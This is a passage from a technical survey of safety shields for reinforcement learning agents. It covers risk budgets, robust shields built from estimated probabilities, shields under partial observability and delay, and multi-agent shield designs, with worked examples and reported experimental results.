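The claim is still correct when $\bar\rho$ equals $\rho$ exactly and the probabilities are known. Any policy that meets the limit can give each next state a risk budget equal to the policy's own probability of failing from there. The weighted average of these budgets is the policy's current probability of failure, so it stays within its current budget, and none of them can be lower than the lowest achievable risk. The shield therefore accepts every step. If $\bar\rho$ is slightly too high, a very cautious policy's budget for some state may be too small.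 The optimality theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gives a weaker result for this case, that under certain conditions some allowed policy earns almost as much reward.

The two results are compatible because the robot declares its risk budget before the coin toss. In the impossibility proof, the shield in the left room cannot distinguish a robot that would use only the left fatal exit from one that would use both. With a risk budget, the first robot can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. The second robot may make the same assignment, but the shield will then stop it in the right room. The declaration gives the shield the information it lacked in the proof, so it can enforce the declared plan on either branch.

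The word "admits" also has a weaker meaning for the budget shield, which admits a policy if *some* assignment of budgets lets the policy run unchanged. Heck and colleagues require the shield to leave the policy unchanged without needing such an assignment. Suppose a designer connects the budget shield to an existing agent that cannot declare anything, and adds a rule that always gives the whole budget to the left room. This rule turns the budget shield into one of the saturated shields. Its decisions then depend only on the history and the present choice, so the theorem applies again. For example, the shield stops a robot that would use the fatal exit only on the right, even though that robot meets the limit.

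With budgets, the agent therefore has to learn both a good division of risk and good actions. In their 2026 experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to choose the budgets. The heuristic cannot violate the limit as long as the shield checks both conditions, but it may prevent the agent from finding some good policies.

A limit on total risk permits some actions that a threshold on each action would forbid. Once the robot is in the left room with a budget of 1, it may walk to certain destruction, because the 50 per cent limit applied to the risk before the coin toss. A designer who objects to this can put a ceiling on the budget of every non-failure state, except where the unavoidable risk is already higher. The ceiling forbids some policies that meet the overall limit, but it keeps the agent from concentrating all its risk in a few situations.

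The limit applies to each run separately, including training runs. With a limit of 1 per cent, an agent that trains for 10,000 runs can fail 100 times on average without the shield breaking its guarantee.

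## What if the model behind the shield is wrong or unknown?

A proof about a shield is a proof about a model. It applies to a real system only if the model allows everything that the system can do. Alshiekh and colleagues express this requirement, which we can call *conformance*, with an *observer function* $f$ that maps each real state to what the shield observes. The model conforms if it accepts every sequence

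$$f(s_0),\ a_0,\ f(s_1),\ a_1,\ \ldots$$

that the real system can produce. It may also accept sequences that never occur. One recorded run can refute conformance, but no finite number of runs can prove it.

Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so their shield guarantees the specification only as long as the observations fit the model. After the first departure, the guarantee no longer rules out a failure, even if the system's behavior matches the model again.

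Suppose the water tank's pump delivers 3 litres per second, although the model allows at most 2. At 93 litres the shield lets the controller open the valve. If no water flows out, the level rises to 96, 99 and 102 litres over the next three seconds. The model allows at most 95 litres after the first second, so the error can be detected from the reading of 96, before the tank overflows. Closing the valve at once would prevent the overflow but break the three-second rule. The designer has to program this response as a fallback, because the published shield no longer restricts the valve at that point. If the pump delivered 10 litres per second, the tank would overflow within the first second, before any reading could show the error.

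### Wrong model, wrong specification or faulty perception

The pump makes the model wrong, but a shield can also fail because the specification is wrong. If the rules for the tank don't mention temperature, the tank can deliver scalding water even though the model is correct and every sensor works. More data about the tank would not help, because no observation contradicts the model, so somebody has to notice that a rule is missing.

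The observer function can be wrong too. Suppose the level sensor reads 3 litres too low. At a true level of 96 litres it shows 93, so the shield allows the controller to open the valve. Three seconds later the tank may hold 102 litres while the sensor shows 99, which is permitted. Every reading fits the model, so the shield cannot detect the fault, and a model learned from these readings would have the same error. If the readings instead jump suddenly, the shield cannot determine whether the sensor or the model is wrong.

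### What trials can show

When the probabilities are unknown, a designer can estimate them from trials. Suppose a drone crashes on 5 of 100 flights through a gap between two buildings, and the highest acceptable risk is 10 per cent. The observed rate of 5 per cent may be too low by luck. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for $N$ independent trials. With a confidence of at least $1-\delta$, the true probability differs from the observed rate by at most

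$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For 99 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\eta$ is $\sqrt{5.30/200}$, or 16.3 percentage points. The true risk could be as high as 21.3 per cent, so 100 flights are not enough to show that the risk is acceptable. If the drone crashes on 500 of 10,000 flights, $\eta$ is 1.6 points and the risk is at most 6.6 per cent, which is acceptable. About 1,060 flights at the same crash rate would have been enough.

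Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives a looser bound than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, is based on the exact distribution of the number of crashes. For 5 crashes in 100 flights, its upper limit is about 13.5 per cent, which is still too high, but for 15 crashes in 300 flights the limit would be low enough.

A model contains many unknown probabilities, and the guarantee holds only if all their intervals are correct at once. The usual method divides the permitted error $\delta$ among the intervals. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, this widens the Hoeffding margin after 10,000 trials only from 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Most of the added work comes from running separate trials for every action in every state.

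Trials are worse at showing that something cannot happen. If no gust occurs on any flight, gusts may still be possible but rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two assumptions that address this problem, neither of which can be established by trials alone. One is that the designer knows the *graph* of the MDP, meaning which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The other is that the designer knows a minimum probability for every possible outcome. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the chance of missing a possible outcome in 530 trials is less than half a per cent. If it is one in a million, the same assurance takes more than five million trials.

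### An adversary that chooses the probabilities

A shield built only from observed rates does not account for their margin of error. If an action causes a crash 5 per cent of the time and the designer tries it ten times, there is a 60 per cent chance that no crash will occur and the shield will treat the action as harmless.

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead lets an adversary choose any probabilities consistent with the data. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contain every probability distribution over the next states in which each probability lies within its interval. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee is the smallest solution of

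$$\rho(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\[2pt] \displaystyle\inf_a \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\rho(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent picks the safest action (the infimum), and the adversary then picks the worst distribution (the supremum). If every interval is a single number, this becomes the equation for known probabilities. If the adversary can give all the probability to any possible outcome, it becomes the safety game.

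The adversary cannot raise every probability to its upper limit, because they must add up to 1. It gives as much as the intervals permit to the riskiest next state, then to the next riskiest, and so on. In cell 4A, flying north leads to a collision in a gust and otherwise to 4B, where the remaining risk is 1 per cent. With a gust probability of exactly 5 per cent, the risk was 5.95 per cent. If the designer has seen 5 gusts in 100 trials, the adversary can choose 21.3 per cent by the Hoeffding margin, and the risk becomes

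$$0.787 \times 0.01 + 0.213 \times 1 \approx 0.221.$$

After 500 gusts in 10,000 trials, it falls to 7.5 per cent.

Small errors in the model add up along a route. If the true risk is 0.5 per cent at each of 20 steps, the total is 9.5 per cent. If the data can only show that the risk per step is at most 1.5 per cent, the adversary can set it to 1.5 per cent at every step, which raises the total to 26 per cent. With too little data, there may be no policy that stays within the limit against this adversary, and then no shield exists.

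When a shield does exist, it assigns risk budgets as it would with known probabilities, but checks them against the worst distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the risk of a run within the limit, both during and after training. The intervals contain the true probabilities with the confidence the designer chose.

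This confidence and the risk limit are easy to confuse. If the confidence is 95 per cent and the limit is 1 per cent, there is up to a 5 per cent chance that the data are misleading, in which case the shield may allow too much risk on every run. Before the data are collected, the chance that a given run will fail could therefore be almost 6 per cent. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.99 per cent takes less than three times as many trials for the same Hoeffding margin.

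The adversary may choose a different distribution at every step, so the guarantee also covers wind that varies within the intervals, but not a stormy season in which gusts become more frequent than the intervals allow.

Experiments on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the safety requirement whenever there was enough data to build them. Shields based on observed rates often violated it with small and moderate samples, even when their agents earned high rewards. With more data, agents with robust shields earned nearly as much reward as agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, with three training runs per setting. That is enough to reveal a large violation but not to confirm a small failure probability, so the case for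 the robust shield depends mainly on the proof.

### Learning from old records or from the agent's own runs

These experiments relied on a simulator that could sample any action in any state. Real machines rarely offer this. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from the records of an earlier policy. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, revise the shield as the agent gathers data during training. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, do the same without knowing the graph. The methods differ in what they assume and prove:

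| Shield | What the designer must have | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Robust (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | A simulator, and either the graph or a minimum probability | With the chosen confidence, the risk of every run stays within the limit |
| From old records (Galesloot and colleagues) | The records, the graph and a list of unsafe states | With the chosen confidence, each allowed action leaves a way to keep the later risk within a threshold |
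| Revised during training (Brorholt and colleagues) | The graph and a system to train on | No limit on failures during training |
| From a learned automaton (Waga and colleagues) | A system whose response depends only on the controller's move and an observable move by the environment | Safety once the automaton covers everything the system can do |

Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding intervals and keep an action if, under the worst probabilities in those intervals, the agent still has a probability above $1-\theta$ of reaching a target without failing. As with other thresholds on single actions, the risk over a whole run can exceed $\theta$. The proof assumes that every state has an action that passes this test. In a state where no action passes, the shield allows the safest action and others almost as safe.

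The records determine what such a shield can permit. If the old policy seldom flew through the gap, the interval for the gap's risk stays wide, and the shield will probably forbid the gap even if it is safe.

The shield is combined with *safe policy improvement*, a group of methods that look for a policy that, with high probability, performs at least nearly as well as the old one. One of them copies the old policy wherever the records contain few examples, including any dangerous actions it took there. The shielded version first removes those actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

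Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally earned more than the unshielded ones, and the difference mostly disappeared as the datasets grew. In Pac-Man, the largest task, with about 118,000 states, even the worst 1 per cent of the shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run. On a frozen lake with holes, agents trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The evidence on safety is indirect because it comes from the rewards. Only failures carry negative rewards, so a negative average indicates a risk of failure, but there can still be a risk when the average is positive.

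### Learning which outcomes are possible

Waga and colleagues begin with a tree of all recorded runs. Each branch records a sequence of moves by the controller and the environment, and what followed. An algorithm then merges two nodes of the tree if their recorded continuations don't contradict each other. This produces a smaller automaton, and solving the usual safety game on it gives a shield. The algorithm repeats this with new data as the agent trains.

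Merging lets the shield generalise. If a drone has crashed in a gust beside one building, the automaton may predict the same crash beside another building where the drone has never flown. But early in training, the algorithm has so little data that almost nothing contradicts a merge, and it could easily combine a safe place with a dangerous one. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if they share a long enough recorded continuation.

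Their shield treats an action as safe if the agent has never tried it. This formally resembles the rule of Alshiekh and colleagues that behaviour outside the model is a win for the controller. But an outcome missing from a designer's model is one the designer believes impossible, while an outcome missing from a learned automaton may just not have happened yet. The shield therefore does not prevent the first crash of a new kind unless merging happens to predict it.

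The shield becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually tries every allowed action and the episodes are long enough to reach every relevant state. The proof does not establish how many episodes this takes. It also requires that only the two players' moves affect the outcome, so Waga and colleagues removed other randomness from their test tasks.

Across seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each, their shield led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than either training without a shield or an earlier method that also learns its model. Compared with no shield, the number fell by about 77 per cent in a car-racing task, but only by about 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid world with two robots. Training with the shield raised the share of test episodes in which the final controller avoided undesired behaviour from 57 to 100 per cent in a taxi task, but lowered it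 from 80 to 73 per cent in the grid world. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield sometimes generalised too far and blocked useful exploration.

### The conflict between gathering data and staying safe

A cautious shield blocks actions about which little is known, and a blocked action produces no data. Suppose the true risk of crashing when flying through the gap is 1 per cent and the limit is 10 per cent. If the observed crash rate matches the true one, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 330 flights to show with 99 per cent confidence that the risk is below the limit. On average, more than three of those flights end in a crash. A shield that requires this evidence in advance will never allow the first flight, even though the true risk is a tenth of the limit.

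If the graph is known, the safety game's shield can still keep the drone in the safe set from the first flight, because the game needs no probabilities. The drone can then measure the effects of the actions that this shield allows. But it learns nothing about the risk of the actions that the shield forbids, which a designer who accepts some risk wants to know.

Using a simulator avoids real crashes, but it may not match the real system. Researchers can also avoid new crashes by using old records, but only because an earlier policy already took the risks. Brorholt and colleagues accept some danger during training. At each step, their agent has a 5 per cent chance of ignoring the shield and picking at random from all actions. Over a 20-step flight, the chance of at least one such choice is 64 per cent. When they limited the random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent tended to stop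 exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the five environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

Another way to encourage exploration is to make the shield *optimistic*. If the data place an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a robust shield forbids the action and an optimistic one allows it. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the robust shield didn't always produce safer policies, even though it is stricter. An agent that finds a mediocre route early will fly it often, which narrows the interval for that route's risk. A safer route that the agent has hardly tried still has a wide interval, and so a higher worst-case risk. The robust shield therefore keeps the agent on the mediocre route.

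Brorholt and colleagues tested their method with 100 repetitions per setting, usually revising the shield every 1,000 episodes. In one environment, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well and had to avoid falling in. These were the final policies:

| Shield in the gravity environment | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| True probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |
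| Learned probabilities, looking 100 steps ahead | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| Learned probabilities, looking 25 steps ahead | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| Learned probabilities, looking 6 steps ahead | 47.1% | 24.61 |

At about the same level of risk, the agent earned less than half as much reward when it had to learn the probabilities. The table also shows that learning the model is not enough if the shield doesn't look far enough ahead. In another environment, the agent chose between two roads and then had to stay on the one it chose for 100 steps. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, it chose the more rewarding road and failed in 40.1 per cent of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it chose the safe road and never failed.

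More frequent revisions did not reliably help. In an environment where the agent had to get past a predator, revising the shield every 250 episodes gave an average reward of −10.74, compared with 6.06 when revising it every 2,000. In an environment with sinkholes, the more frequent revisions gave the higher reward, 78.71 against 57.93. Each revision changes which actions the agent is allowed to take, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

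### Shields inside learned world models

The interval methods count what happens after each action in each state, which is impractical when a state is a camera image. A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of actions, often in a compressed internal code. Brorholt and colleagues describe a method by Goodall and Belardinelli that simulates future trajectories in such a model to estimate the probability of staying safe, so it can detect a danger several steps before the failure. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* describes an approach that is closer to a safety game because a learned disturbance policy searches for ways to force a failure.

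Researchers measure the safety of these methods rather than prove it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields based on learned dynamics generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Simulating 10,000 flights in a world model shows the crash rate *in the model* to within 1.6 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence, but not how far that rate is from the real one. To prove safety, the designer would also need a bound on the network's prediction error that holds wherever the agent might go, including places the training data don't cover. The safety game could then treat the error as another move by the adversary.

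## What if the controller sees only part of the state, acts late or is one of several?

The safety game assumes that a single controller knows the exact current state and acts on it at once. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms that look identical and must leave by the left or the right door. In room 1 the left door opens onto a lift shaft, and in room 2 the right door does. The other two doors lead to a corridor. If the robot knows which room it is in, it can take the door to the corridor, so both rooms are in the safe set. But if it can't tell the rooms apart, it has no safe choice, because either door could open onto the shaft.

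### A game on sets of states

We can still use a safety game if we change what counts as a state. Let $K$ be the set of all states that fit everything the controller has done and observed so far. If the controller takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, the new set is

$$K' = \{s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s \in K \text{ under } a, \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce } z\}.$$

A set is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. The controller picks $a$, the adversary picks $z$, and the usual backward search runs on sets instead of single states. In the example, the search keeps {room 1} and {room 2} but removes {room 1, room 2}, because the controller must choose the same action for every state in the set. If the robot had time to read the room number before leaving, the search would also keep {room 1, room 2}, since either reading narrows the set to one room.

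The controller now needs a memory, because two robots with the same view of the same room can have different sets $K$ if one saw the room number earlier. $K$ stores everything from the past that matters for safety.

The drawback is that a game with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states, which is about a million for 20 states and 137 billion for 37. Many of these sets can never arise, but the number that can is still exponential in $n$ in the worst case.

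### Shields for partially observed decision processes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields from such sets for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The designer needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. Each shield keeps the agent away from failures and from dead ends, which are states where it could no longer be certain of eventually reaching its goal. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will then reach the goal with probability 1, though it may take a long time.

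A model used only to avoid failure may include outcomes that never occur, but a model used to reach the goal must have exactly the right set of possible outcomes. Otherwise, the shield might let the agent wait for a helpful gust of wind that never comes.

Deciding whether a policy can meet both requirements is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every problem. But a solver that avoids listing every set was fast enough for the six test tasks, taking 2 seconds for a maze with 37 states and 167 seconds for the largest task, which had 5,976 states.

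Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each task. An agent could fail at most once per episode. The table shows the average number of failures for REINFORCE, one of the five learning algorithms they tested:

| Shield | Failures during training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
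| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The gradual version applied the shield with a probability that fell over time. Failures were rare during training partly because the shield was preventing them, so the 5 failures after training are better evidence that the agent had learned to be safe. Withdrawing the shield gradually might also have helped the Snake agents, which did badly without their shields, but even 5 failures are too many where a failure is catastrophic.

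An agent that knows $K$ can still act unsafely. In the maze, an unshielded agent that received $K$ as an input headed south, the direction with the highest estimated reward, although this risked a collision from some of the cells it might have been in. It crashed two steps later. A shield would have forbidden the move because it allows only moves that are safe from every cell in $K$.

The shields generally sped up learning. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47. Shields helped little in a task where the agent had to evade a faster robot. The shield mostly blocked moves that rarely led to a collision, and even with it a random agent reached the goal in only 8 per cent of episodes. In a refuelling task with very short episodes, an unshielded agent could do better than a shielded one, because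 it risked running out of fuel while the shielded agent had to turn back and recharge.

Later research has tried to build these shields from smaller parts, as in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), and has extended them to several agents that each see something different.

### Acting on old information

Sensors, processors and networks take time, so a controller may receive each observation $\delta$ steps late. By then it has chosen $\delta$ further actions without seeing their results. It knows the last reported state $s$ and the queue of actions since then, so we can treat

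$$(s, a_1, \ldots, a_\delta)$$

as one state of a larger safety game. The same construction works if observations arrive at once but actions take effect late. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) takes this second view and notes that it loses no generality. Either way, the controller must choose each action knowing only the state $\delta$ steps before the action takes effect.

The car approaching a wall shows that the same position and speed can be safe with one queue of commands and dangerous with another. At 20 m/s, with brakes of 8 m/s² and a push of up to 2 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. If commands take half a second to reach the brakes and the car is coasting, in the worst case it travels 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s before the brakes respond. It then needs another 36.75 metres to stop, for a total of 47 metres. With a one-second delay, the total is 61.3 metres.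 But if the commands already on their way are for full braking, the car still needs only 33.3 metres.

A longer delay can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it, because a controller with a shorter delay can wait before using each observation and so copy any strategy that works with the longer one. Even a one-step delay makes some states unsafe. For example, the robot that has to avoid the cart in one of two corridors is safe only if it sees the cart before choosing a corridor, and a one-step delay prevents that.

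With three actions and a delay of three steps, the queue of pending actions multiplies the number of states by 27. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) describes a more practical algorithm that increases the delay one step at a time. A state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it before increasing the delay.

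Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, used this algorithm to build shields for the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, a reckless driving program approached a crossing without traffic lights while another car approached from the side. The model recorded each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million combinations. Building the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one half-second step, 48 for two steps and 167 for three. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and often released the brakes again when the other car did not behave as dangerously as it could have. The cars never collided in the situations tested.

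A similar shield for pedestrians took 0.8 seconds to compute with no delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. Rounding errors in the model occasionally led the car into a state where the shield permitted no action. The car never broke the safety rule, but the proof did not cover it in those states.

To measure the cost of caution, Cano Córdoba and colleagues had a robot collect treasures in a grid while a child chased it. These are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps:

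| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37 per cent fewer treasures, because it had to stay further from the place where it last saw the child. When this shield replaced an action, it chose the replacement that kept the robot the most steps from a collision, averaged over the positions the robot might be in. Another version, which chose states that would stay safe under the longest delay, did about equally well but can take longer to compute.

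### One shield for all agents

When several agents share an environment, the simplest approach is to treat them as one controller that chooses a *joint action*, one action for each agent. But the numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots on a grid of 100 cells, with five actions each, have 10,000 joint positions and 25 joint actions, while six robots have $10^{12}$ and 15,625.

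ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested such a *central* shield. If the agents' joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalises only the agents it overrules. They could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Their alternative is a set of *factored* shields, each of which guards a region of the map, such as a 3×3 block of cells. To cross a border, a robot needs permission from one shield to leave and from the other to join. If either shield refuses, the robot stays where it is, and each shield is built to handle such refusals. The computation a shield requires depends on how many robots its region can hold, not on the total number of robots.

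Pairs of robots trained for 1,000 episodes on each of four maps, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average number of steps the trained robots needed to reach their targets:

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

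Only the unshielded robots collided. The factored shields added some time on every map compared with the central shield, but they also worked with four agents in two navigation tasks. Over 20,000 training episodes in those tasks, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. The unshielded agents still earned more reward in the second task.

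*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the lost time to the borders, where neighbouring shields don't share information and so can reject harmless crossings and leave agents stuck. It proposes merging the shields of nearby agents during operation. Brorholt and colleagues point out that these merged shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety for ever.

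### How separate shields can fail together

Central and factored shields both have to exchange information during operation. If the agents cannot communicate, each needs its own shield, and the separate shields can permit actions that are unsafe in combination. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a bridge that can carry only one of them. Each robot can enter or wait, and its shield sees only its own position. If the designer treats a position as safe because it is safe in some situations, each shield permits its robot to enter. This is safe as long as the other robot waits, but the bridge collapses if both enter.

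Brorholt and colleagues use an abstract version of this example. Their first correction counts a local state as safe only if *every* joint state that looks the same to the agent is safe. This prevents the joint failure, but being on the bridge then counts as unsafe, so neither robot may ever enter it.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) recovers some of the lost freedom by computing a central shield and then splitting it. Each agent receives its own list of actions, and every combination of actions from the lists must be safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) explains that the method starts from one safe joint action and adds actions to the lists as long as every combination stays safe. On the bridge, it could start with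 both robots waiting and then add "enter" to the first robot's list. It could not then add "enter" to the second robot's list, because both robots might enter.

The lists forbid the second robot to cross even when the first isn't trying to, so the split shield is stricter than the central one. Still, in several tasks, agents with split shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in a grid world, compared with thousands during training without a shield. Splitting the shield removes the need to communicate, but the central shield must still be computed.

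The 2022 method also required all agents to observe the same information, a restriction that Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, set out to remove. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent a shield that tracks what the whole system might be doing, given that agent's own observations. They tested it with two randomly moving agents on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles. Without shields, the agents collided in 72.7 per cent of runs. With their most permissive shields, the agents never collided, and the results depended on how far each agent could see:

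| Range of vision | Both agents reached their targets | A shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| Own cell only | 29.5% | 32.5% |

A more cautious shield never ran out of safe actions, but it often kept the agents in place, and they reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs.

### Relying on other agents' guarantees

The compositional method of Brorholt and colleagues avoids the central computation. In one of their examples, each car in a line must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front, and a collision disables both cars. A car in the middle cannot guarantee its gap alone, because the car behind may hit it and leave it unable to move, so the game for this car has no winning strategy.

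The remedy is to let each car rely on a guarantee from the car behind. The last car has nothing behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions to guarantee that the car won't hit the one in front. The next car's shield can then assume that its car won't be hit from behind, and so on up the line. In general, the designer numbers the agents and gives each a local requirement $\varphi_i$. Agent $i$'s shield has to enforce $\varphi_i$ only in a game that excludes the behaviour forbidden by $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_{i-1}$. The first agent's guarantee holds unconditionally, so the second agent's assumption is true, and the same argument extends to the remaining agents.

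The numbering prevents the shields from relying on each other in a circle. In the bridge example, suppose that the robots now see each other but choose at the same moment, and that both local requirements are "the bridge never collapses". If the first shield may assume that the second enforces this requirement, its construction can delete the joint action in which both robots enter. In the game that remains, entering is always harmless for the first robot, so its shield permits it. By the same reasoning, the second shield permits its robot to enter. Both derivations are valid under their assumptions, but neither shield blocks anything, and the bridge collapses when both robots enter.

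If the shields are ordered, the first can assume nothing. It could guarantee that the first robot never enters, and the second shield could rely on this guarantee and let its robot cross.

Local shields took far less time to compute than a central one. For three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. After they cut the maximum gap between cars from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds, about 1,500 times less. With the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use copies of it. For a chemical plant with ten production units, computing the local shields took less than a second.

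The agents could also learn one at a time, provided that none depended on an agent that had not yet learned. In the plant, this reduced the cost to 172, compared with 292 for a shielded policy that controlled all the units together and 291 for the best unshielded agents. In the line of ten cars, the best unshielded policy had a lower cost than the shielded cars, 16,854 against 26,435, because it kept smaller gaps at the risk of crashing. The designer still has to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art.

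### When a circle of promises is sound

Some systems have no natural first agent. On a ring road, every car has another behind it, so each needs a guarantee from the next all the way round. The cars can still be safe, because if all are undamaged and have room to stop, each shield can prevent its own car from hitting the one in front during the next step. The first collision would require a shield to fail while its car was still undamaged. Each car relies only on what the others have already done, whereas each robot at the bridge relied on what the other would do in the same step.

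Adalat and colleagues give a general test that can tell such cases apart. Each agent makes a promise, and together the promises must imply the safety requirement for the whole system. The test then computes the largest set $W$ of joint states in which no promise is broken and every agent $i$ can receive a non-empty list of actions $R_i$ such that

$$\text{every joint action in } R_1 \times \cdots \times R_n \text{ keeps the system in } W.$$

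This is the usual greatest fixpoint, except that each agent has a list instead of a single action. If the initial state is in $W$, the agents can rely on one another's promises, even circularly, because the computation has checked all the promises together. At the bridge, the test rejects lists that let both robots enter but accepts lists that let one enter while the other waits.

In one of their six test environments, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. If the runner's shield allowed for every possible action by the other two, it would have to keep the runner away from the doors. If the other two promise to stay on their plates, the shield can let the runner through. The agents can also try several sets of promises during training and keep the one that earns the most reward, as long as each set has passed the test and they switch only between episodes.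 But the test runs on the joint states of all the agents, together with the automata that track their promises, so it has the exponential growth that the ordered method avoids.
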